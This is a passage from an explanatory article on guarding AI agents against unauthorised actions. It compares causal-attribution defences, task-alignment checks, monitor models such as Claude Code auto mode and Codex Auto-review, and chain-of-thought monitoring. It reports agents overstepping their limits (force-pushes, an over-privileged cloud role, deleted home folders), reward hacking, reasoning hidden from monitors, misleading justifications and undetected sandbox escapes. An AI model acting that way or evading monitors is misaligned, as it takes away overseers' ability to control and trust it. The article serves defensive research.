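| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% → 0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times as long |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times as long |
| DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 1.38 times as long |

CausalArmor adds much less delay than AttriGuard because it cleans only the text it has flagged. But it lowered the stronger models' completion rates on AgentDojo tasks by six or seven percentage points.

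Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

Pr(success) ≤ T × M × e<sup>−(β+γ)</sup>.

*T* is the number of steps and *M* the number of malicious actions available. *β* is the model's preference for the right action when the untrusted text is absent, and *γ* is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference, both in log-probability. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, a combined preference of 10 limits the risk to about 0.23%. A combined preference of 3 gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The derivation also assumes that the cleaning works, which an attacker would try to prevent.

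An attacker could try to spread an instruction over several messages so that no single one has much influence. The same problem could arise if two messages contained the same instruction, because removing either would leave the other in place. Kim and colleagues argue that most attacks still need one decisive piece of text, but they suggest that future work test groups of messages together.

Neither causal test solves the lamp's third history. "Sort out order 7316" did lead the agent to issue the refund, and weakening the ticket's language wouldn't change how the agent read those words. CausalArmor might flag the ticket, since the customer's complaint also makes a refund more likely. But the cleaning model would find no instruction to remove, and the agent would probably propose the same refund again. The published procedure runs that second proposal without another test.

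### Influence is not permission

A sound call can depend heavily on what a tool returned. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent looks up her account number, which has to influence the transfer, but the user, not the lookup, chose Alice as the recipient. Similarly, the worker asked for the $40 kettle refund, but the amount came from the order database.

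The team built 24 pairs of cases to test whether causal scores reflect this difference. Both cases in a pair had the same authorised action, but the user supplied a needed value in one and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, under both scoring models. With Llama, the score moved by 1.18 on average. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a payment to a different person, moved it by only 0.53.

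Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, but no threshold separated them cleanly from authorised ones. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions missed 75% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. These figures apply to CausalArmor only indirectly. Its code for this step wasn't available, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the measure from the CausalArmor paper, and they tested the score without the cleaning that follows it.

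They ran AttriGuard itself, and it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that it blocked unauthorised calls more often. Of the calls that reached AttriGuard's final judge, the judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls reappeared unchanged in the rerun and so never reached the judge, compared with 70 of the 240 authorised ones.

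AttriGuard did better when the agent continued after a blocked call. In live runs of 14 tasks with a planted instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked a wrong call, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised in 12 of 13 cases.

The live runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. After some blocks, the next batch of calls ran without the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which led to the unauthorised outcome.

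Authorised calls were wrongly blocked nine times, and the agent never went on to achieve the outcome the user wanted. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. In the kettle example, the worker could then approve the $40 refund even if the causal test flagged it because of where the amount came from.

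## Fourth view: have a second model judge the call

Causal tests can't reliably show whether the user authorised a call, so people who hold the fourth view have a second model judge that. This *monitor model* receives the proposed call and some of the conversation, and decides whether the call should run.

One argument for using a second model is that requests vary too much for anyone to write rules for all of them. Unlike a fixed rule about deleting branches, a model that reads the request can tell a user who typed "delete login-test on the server", naming one branch, from one who typed "clean up old branches".

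Strict rules also tend to loosen, as the allow-rules in Claude Code showed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that begins with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

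Trębacz and colleagues point out that if the main agent judged its own calls, it would be under pressure to treat the approval step as an obstacle, because it is optimised to complete the user's task. The agent at PocketOS treated a failed login this way and found another token. A monitor model only has to decide whether a call should run, and it is not rewarded for finishing the task. Keeping the decision in a separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

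As with PlanGuard's planner, though, a monitor with similar training to the agent's may misread a request in the same way.

### Does the call help the user?

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of this idea. It proposed checking whether an instruction serves the user's task, instead of whether it is harmful. In one example, a user wants the steps for making carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer tells assistants to add recipes and costs for every other dish. A filter that looks for harmful text might find nothing wrong with the footer, even though its instruction is unrelated to making carbonara.

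Task Shield works like this:

1. A language model extracts the tasks from the user's messages and keeps them as a list, *T*.
2. It extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and from whatever the tools return. Each proposed tool call counts as an instruction too.
3. It scores each instruction *e* from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks *t*, and adds up the scores: C(e) = Σ<sub>t∈T</sub> c(e, t).
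4. If the total for a tool call is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent what the user wanted.

The scores have several levels because many useful calls don't complete the user's task. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free gets a high score. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, since the budget may not be among them.

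On AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed 69.79% of its tasks while under attack, up from 50.08%, because it was no longer carrying out the attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 6.25%. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, on models that are now long out of date, and they acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the shield.

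Unlike a plan written in advance, Task Shield can handle "complete my to-do list", because it reads the list before deciding whether paying the electricity bill contributes to that request. But an item an attacker added to the list may seem to contribute just as much.

OpenAI offers developers a simpler check of the same kind. In the example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, and the check blocks the transfer. The default model takes about 1.5 seconds per check. On a test set of 1,000 synthetic conversations, GPT-5 caught 99.8% of the bad cases at a false-block rate of 1%.

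Those figures are less impressive than they look. Half of the test cases were bad, so about 99% of the blocks were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 calls were bad, about 9% of the blocks would be correct at the same two rates. The bad cases were also easy to spot, such as an agent looking up the user's bank accounts while scheduling a meeting.

Asking whether a call helps the user also misses overeager actions, because those do help. OpenAI's check deliberately lets through related actions that help accomplish the goal. Here is how the refunds from the earlier examples compare under that question and a stricter one:

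| Refund | Does it help with the request? | Did the worker authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for the kettle | Yes | Yes |
| $15 shipping on an earlier order | Arguably | No |
| $125 for the whole order | In part | No |
| $480 on another order | No | No |
| $64.50 after "Summarise the ticket" | No | No |
| $64.50 after "Sort out order 7316" | Apparently | Unclear |

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, uses the stricter question. Anthropic announced it as a research preview on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and it became available to all users in July.

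Most calls never reach the monitor model. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Calls to tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own allow-rules, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
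3. Everything else goes to the monitor. That includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and handing work to another agent.

The monitor works in two stages. The first instructs the model to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer with a single token, yes or no. Calls that pass this stage run. If a call is flagged, the model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic uses the slower reasoning only on the minority that are flagged.

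The monitor's instructions include more than twenty default block rules against things like destroying data, sending it to outsiders, turning off logging, running code from unknown sources and skipping reviews on shared systems. Users can add rules, name the servers they trust and write exceptions. The monitor checks the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user said. It is supposed to judge what a call would do, however the call is worded. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the monitor should judge the program.

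Anthropic made the instructions on authorisation deliberately conservative. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. In one case inside the company, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude picked a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch.

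Auto mode's default rules are about code, but a shop could apply the same principle to refunds. The worker named the kettle and its order, so the monitor should allow the $40 refund. The agent picked the earlier order by itself, so the monitor should block the $15 refund, which few of the checks in the previous sections could do reliably. "Sort out order 7316" leaves the choice of remedy to the agent, so a strict monitor would block that refund too. The $125 refund is harder to judge, because auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tools' results, so it wouldn't have the kettle's price.

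But auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. An agent that might have asked the worker about order 7316 could instead go ahead with a refund, leaving only the monitor to detect that the request was ambiguous.

When the monitor blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

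When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. The monitor therefore also judges the instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the real user typed. The attacks that got past teams of CaMeL agents exploited the same weakness.

A separate filter scans what the tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like a planted instruction. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the filter, redirect the agent, and then get it to make a call that the monitor accepts.

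### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published test results for auto mode in March 2026. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Acceptable calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
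| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks. It also let through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

The 17% comes from very few cases. If it means 9 of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which could also be harder for a model to notice.

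Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully approve every action themselves.

### Mistaking vague words for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. Cleaning up can involve a force-push, but the user never mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as standing permission.

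The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose the worker had typed "Refund the kettle and make sure the customer is happy." A monitor checking for permission to refund the $15 shipping fee would find that "make sure the customer is happy" sounds like permission, but the phrase doesn't mention the earlier order or a second payment.

The fourth view uses a model instead of a fixed rule because a model can interpret what people say, but interpretation is where the monitor failed most often. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

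Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter standard, which requires the user's message to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, and the monitor should block the next one like it. Anthropic's newer tests don't include a rerun of the 52 cases, so it is hard to say how much the stricter standard has reduced the 17%.

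It also makes the agent more tiresome to work with. A user who really meant "force-push whatever you need to" has to spell out each branch or write a permanent exception. If enough users write broad exceptions, auto mode will have the same problem as the allow-rules it replaced.

Prohibitions are simpler for the monitor to apply. If the user types "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the monitor should block matching calls until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks the condition has been met. But the monitor finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time it checks a call. When a conversation gets long, Claude Code condenses the older parts, and the message with the restriction can disappear. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a fixed rule that denies the action.

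### What a block or a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a shop could learn from a monitor with these error rates. Suppose a million calls reach it and 1,000 of them are unsound. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, it blocks 830 unsound calls and 3,996 acceptable ones. Only about 17% of its blocks are then correct. (It is a coincidence that this matches the miss rate.)

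The monitor allows 170 unsound calls. The ratio in the odds formula is 0.17/0.996, or about 0.17, so the rate of unsound calls falls from 1 in 1,000 among all calls to about 1 in 5,900 among allowed calls. Given the confidence interval, the rate among allowed calls could be anywhere from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 11,000.

The results depend heavily on how common unsound calls are to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure for real use.

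| Unsound calls before the check | Share of blocks that are correct | Unsound calls among those allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 1 in 580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |

The judge makes five wrong blocks for every right one, but a wrong block usually requires only one retry. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 acceptable calls on average to reach the twenty blocks at which Claude Code turns to the user. Using the fast filter alone would reduce the unsound share of allowed calls to about 1 in 13,900, but it would also block 85 of every 1,000 acceptable calls, which few people would tolerate.

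These rates also make some success stories hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But a session in which the monitor judges 26 acceptable calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. We can't tell whether the monitor stopped anything dangerous without knowing how long Gusto's sessions were.

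Retries cause a different problem, because each one gives the monitor another chance to miss. If an agent reworded a dangerous call three times, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the monitor would probably object to similar calls for similar reasons. But the calculation explains why both companies limit repeated blocks. In March, Anthropic's system ended a run that reached the limit with no user present, whereas the current version blocks the action and lets the agent keep working.

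### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent relies more on a sandbox, where Codex can by default read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands there, without network access. It must request permission to do anything else. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review, released in April 2026, which sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the environment, the company's security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI (2026) uses it for its own engineers' work, where the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically but approves high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. The reviewer can also make read-only checks before deciding, though OpenAI's developer documentation, *Auto-review*, notes that it rarely does.

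Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the scale with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reasons and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer still checks that retry. It treats the approval as evidence and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

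A shop using this design would have to make sure that refunds reach the reviewer. Auto-review judges calls to outside tools only if the tool's description or the user's settings mark them as needing approval. If nobody had marked `issue_refund` that way, all the refunds in the examples would go through without review.

The published tests cover both usability and safety:

| What Trębacz and colleagues measured | Result |
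|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions that it refused | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that it refused | 99.3% |
| Harder monitoring benchmark, runs with at least one refusal | 96.1% |

The first figure comes from requests that users approved in March 2026. If all of those requests were acceptable, the false-block rate was 0.9%. But OpenAI built Auto-review partly because people approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

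The 99.3% covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable for a coding agent. But a shop might want to stop every unauthorised refund, and a reviewer that looks for serious or irreversible harm would probably let a $15 one through.

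OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overeagerness isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI tested synthetic cases and Anthropic tested real ones. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

The sandbox does make the reviewer's job easier by reducing the number of acceptable actions it has to judge. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions were unsound and all 10 tried to leave the sandbox. They would make up 1.4% of the 720 requests, compared with 0.1% of all actions. At the published rates, the reviewer would refuse about nine of them and about six acceptable requests, so most of its refusals would be correct. Auto mode's first two tiers should help in the same way. But the reviewer never sees an unsound action that stays inside the sandbox, such as deleting the wrong file in the project folder.

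Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports from July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Usually, the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The reports don't show that a reviewer would have caught the mistake, and the sandbox alone might have prevented the damage.

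### Newer versions and admitted limits

Both systems have changed since those tests. Interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, and its default monitor is Claude Sonnet 5, which replaced the Sonnet 4.6 used in the March tests. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August, auto mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, far more than human testers blocked when they saw the same commands.

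Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

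Some of the other improvements make auto mode more like the first view. The monitor is now supposed to refuse any attempt to send code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks for it, so vague consent should no longer matter, at least for this category. Users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In April, a dedicated model name, "codex-auto-review", replaced a fixed reference to GPT-5.4 in the code for Codex's reviewer (Vaughan, 2026, *Purpose-Built Agent Models*). OpenAI can point that name at a different model, and the April tests used GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted. Since August, users have been able to send Codex's approval requests to Auto-review with a single command-line option (Vaughan, 2026, *When Policies Change Probabilities*).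 OpenAI also lists Auto-review among its controls for agents that run continuously.

Neither company presents its monitor as a guarantee. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review sensitive operations. At OpenAI, human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are working on fixes but don't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees.

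They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic, and argues that a monitor that judges actions can catch a model hiding bad reasons if the action breaks a block rule. The lamp refund wouldn't break one, even if the agent cared only about closing tickets. If the worker had asked for the refund, the monitor would be right to allow it. The agent's aims would then show only in its reasoning, or in later calls the worker hadn't asked for.

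## Should the judge read the agent's own explanation?

Auto mode's monitor never reads what the agent writes about its own calls, because Anthropic removes that text first. OpenAI runs monitors that read what its models write while they work. Good arguments support both choices.

If the agent wrote down why it made each call, reading that explanation could help the judge distinguish the three refunds in the lamp example, which are the same call and differ only in what led to them. The argument against reading it is that an agent can write a persuasive explanation that isn't true.

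Suppose the shop added a required text field called `justification` to its refund tool and let the monitor read it. The agent might write:

| What the worker typed | A revealing justification | An unhelpful one |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund order 7316" | "The worker asked for this refund." | "The lamp arrived broken and cost $64.50." |
| "Summarise the ticket" | "The ticket tells AI assistants to refund the order." | "The lamp arrived broken and cost $64.50." |
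| "Sort out order 7316" | "The worker probably means a refund, but might want a new lamp sent." | "The lamp arrived broken and cost $64.50." |

The unhelpful justification is always true, so an agent can leave the monitor uninformed without stating anything false. A schema check can require the justification field, but it accepts any text there.

An honest justification would help most with "Sort out order 7316", because the agent may have noticed the ambiguity and written it down.

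A justification is also different from a *chain of thought*, the text a model writes mainly to work out how to do a task. The model writes a justification for whoever approves the call. Most of the published evidence is about chains of thought, so it may not carry over to a `justification` field.

### What Anthropic tried

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that the thing it is trying to delete is definitely its own.

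When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' results to the monitor's input, the monitor got worse at judging overeager actions. The calls-only version described earlier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users wanted, so Anthropic settled on the user's messages plus the calls. It suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing on the decision.

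This is the most relevant published comparison for deciding what a monitor should read, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic gives no figures for it. The test added the agent's messages and the tools' results at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. If it used the same 52 overeager actions as Anthropic's other results, each action counts for about two percentage points, and a small drop could be chance.

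Removing the text also has a drawback. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the monitor can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this to keep planted instructions away from the monitor.

Other researchers have also found that monitors can do better with less to read. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* calls this the "less-is-more" effect and tests extracting the relevant parts of the record first, then judging only those. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this raised the detection rate on a test of sabotaged code by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. In other settings the gain was smaller or absent. Part of what Anthropic saw could therefore be due to the monitor's difficulty with long records rather than to persuasion.

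### The case for reading the reasoning

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should monitor models' reasoning for "the intent to misbehave". They called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safeguards.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI reads its own agents' reasoning to catch misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. They add that reasoning may also reveal a model's goals and its reasons for acting, which a monitor can't always get from the actions.

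Reading the reasoning seems to help. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) cites a result from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of coding agents' runs that includes many reward hacks. When the dataset's creators removed the reasoning, their monitor's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.92. This means that, given a randomly chosen hack and a randomly chosen honest run, the monitor rated the honest run as more suspicious 8% of the time instead of 3%.

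*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap between monitors that read only a model's final output and monitors that read its reasoning. The models were small and had an experimental design that runs text through the same layers several times. The researchers gave them cues that could influence their answers and asked for a brief explanation with each answer. In several examples, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning but not in its explanation. These are selected examples from a tiny model, but they are a reason to expect a `justification` field to reveal less than a chain of thought.

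Guan and colleagues ask only for *monitorability*, meaning that a monitor can predict the property of interest from the reasoning. The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete record of how the model reached its decision. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" while doing a long multiplication, a monitor that knows the answer can still follow. Reasoning isn't monitorable if the relevant information is missing or is in a form the monitor can't understand. For the lamp, the monitor would need only enough information to tell whether the worker or the ticket prompted the refund.

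Monitoring works best when an agent can't misbehave without thinking it through in writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the condition that whenever a harmful action *requires* reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in the text in a readable form. That is promising for complicated schemes such as breaking out of a sandbox, but refunding a lamp takes so little thought that an agent could follow the line in the ticket and write nothing about it.

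### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers can test this by slipping a hint to the answer into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and the model's reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran such tests in 2025. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Those models are now old, but the test resembles the lamp's second history quite closely, with the planted line in place of the hint.

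Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, changed the reasoning instead of the question.

1. An agent built on GPT-4o answered a question step by step.
2. Another model rewrote the first step to contradict the original.
3. The agent continued from the altered step and gave a new answer, *a\**.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the similarity *S* between *a\** and the original answer, *a*.

The faithfulness score is φ = 1 − S(a, a\*), so an answer that doesn't change scores zero. In 76.7% of 30 audited cases, the answer stayed essentially the same. One agent had to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and it still gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "theater".

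That conclusion goes too far. Khanzadeh also found that the agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. If someone altered the lamp agent's notes to read "the worker did not ask for a refund", a sensible agent would reread the worker's message and make the refund anyway, and its reasoning would count as theater by this measure.

Answers stayed the same after the change in 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but in only 20% of maths questions. This fits the idea that written reasoning matters most when the model needs it to get the answer. However, these rates can't all come from the same 30 cases, because 96% requires at least 23 cases and 92% at least 12. The paper also mentions a set of 500 questions, so the rates by subject may come from a larger sample, but it doesn't explain this.

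Models can also write one thing and do another. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests for forbidden data in fields such as medicine and finance. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had called the tools to look up and export the patient data.

Their main measure counts runs in which the model made a forbidden call and refused in its final message. But they scored only the message that came after all the calls had finished, so a model that looked up patient records, realised what they were and then declined to share them would count. That lookup is still forbidden, but it doesn't show that the model refused and acted at the same moment, and a monitor judging the call beforehand couldn't have read the refusal.

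A second measure, *risk-acknowledged departure*, is closer to the monitor's problem. It counts runs in which the model names a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira could apply it only to DeepSeek and Claude, because the other models didn't show their reasoning. They say their ten search patterns undercount such cases. They also cite an earlier benchmark, ODCV-Bench, which put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In that benchmark, models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases.

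These cases favour reading the reasoning. Suppose the lamp agent wrote "the worker only asked for a summary, so this refund may not be authorised" but made the refund anyway. Its stated concern would be accurate, and a monitor that read it would have an easy decision.

### When the monitor depends on the agent's account

Average accuracy can hide how much a monitor relies on the agent's own account. Shiromani and Richter found that a monitor that read only the agent's actions caught about 77% of 1,095 reward hacks from Terminal Wrench. The other 23% were caught only when the monitor also read the agent's reasoning.

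A monitor from another company caught 96% of a sample of these harder cases when it had the real reasoning, and 4% when it had an innocent-sounding account instead, with the actions unchanged.

The overall figure hardly reveals this. If a monitor catches a share *v* of the hacks that are visible in the actions and a share *r* of the others, its overall catch rate is

0.77*v* + 0.23*r*.

When *v* is 100%, the overall rate is 77% even if the monitor catches none of the hard cases. Shiromani and Richter recommend that developers report *r* separately.

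They also told a monitor to distrust the agent's account and judge only what the commands achieved. It did no better on the altered records, even though the commands were identical. This supports Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's text, since telling a monitor to disregard it may not work. Of the defences in the study, only information from outside the agent's record helped much. Auto mode's monitor always gets such information, because it sees the worker's message.

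Real agents were less convincing than the altered records. When Shiromani and Richter told three agents to cheat on 27 tasks, a monitor calibrated on each model's honest work caught all 127 hacks, though 13 only narrowly. Those agents had no feedback from the monitor and hadn't trained against it, and an agent with either advantage could probably hide its cheating better.

Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch it even when its actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend monitoring the chain of thought alongside Auto-review.

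If a good explanation could overturn a block, the agent would gain by being persuasive. The shop could instead have one monitor judge the call without the explanation and a second read the reasoning, and stop the refund if *either* flags it. A false explanation could still fool the second monitor, but the agent would also have to get past the first. This setup would also block more acceptable refunds. If each monitor wrongly stopped 0.4% of them and the two never stopped the same one, together they would wrongly stop 0.8%.

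### Will the reasoning stay readable?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports encouraging results from a March 2026 test in which 13 models were told to write their reasoning in a particular way, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, depending on the model. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, then kept failing. A model that can't avoid certain words in its reasoning will probably also struggle to hide a motive there. But OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for hiding something on purpose.

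OpenAI was more pessimistic by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better base models can do more without writing anything down. In March, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, made one small model less able to control its reasoning. The November study found that it can also increase this control.

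In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the same trend from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though this was hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

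Monitors that ignore the agent's reasoning are also becoming less effective. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

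Agents also behave differently when they know someone is reading. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* likewise found that monitors that read an agent's reasoning worked much better when the agent didn't know about them. This counts against the `justification` field, because asking the agent to justify each refund tells it that someone will check.

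Training could make things worse. If a company rewarded agents for refunds that the monitor approved, the agents might learn to write whatever gets approval. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on its models' reasoning for similar reasons, but it has accidentally graded some of that reasoning. It investigated and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence fairly reassuring, and estimated that it removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

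Training might also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Requiring a reason so that the agent thinks first

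A shop could also require a reason so that the agent checks its own action. If the agent has to explain a refund before making it, it may notice that the worker asked only for a summary. This can work even if nobody else reads the reason.

The evidence that this makes tool calls safer is weak. Cartagena and Teixeira compared three prompts: a neutral one, one that encouraged models to use their tools freely, and one that told them to verify that an action was authorised and appropriate before calling any tool. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied across the prompts by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

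Wording matters, but those ranges include the effect of *encouraging* tool use. The cautious prompt also forbade access to sensitive data without permission, which could have made the difference without any extra thinking. It didn't require the model to write down its checks. Even with this prompt, in 219 runs a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. If a third of the roughly 13,500 runs with improper requests used the cautious prompt, those 219 are about 5% of that third.

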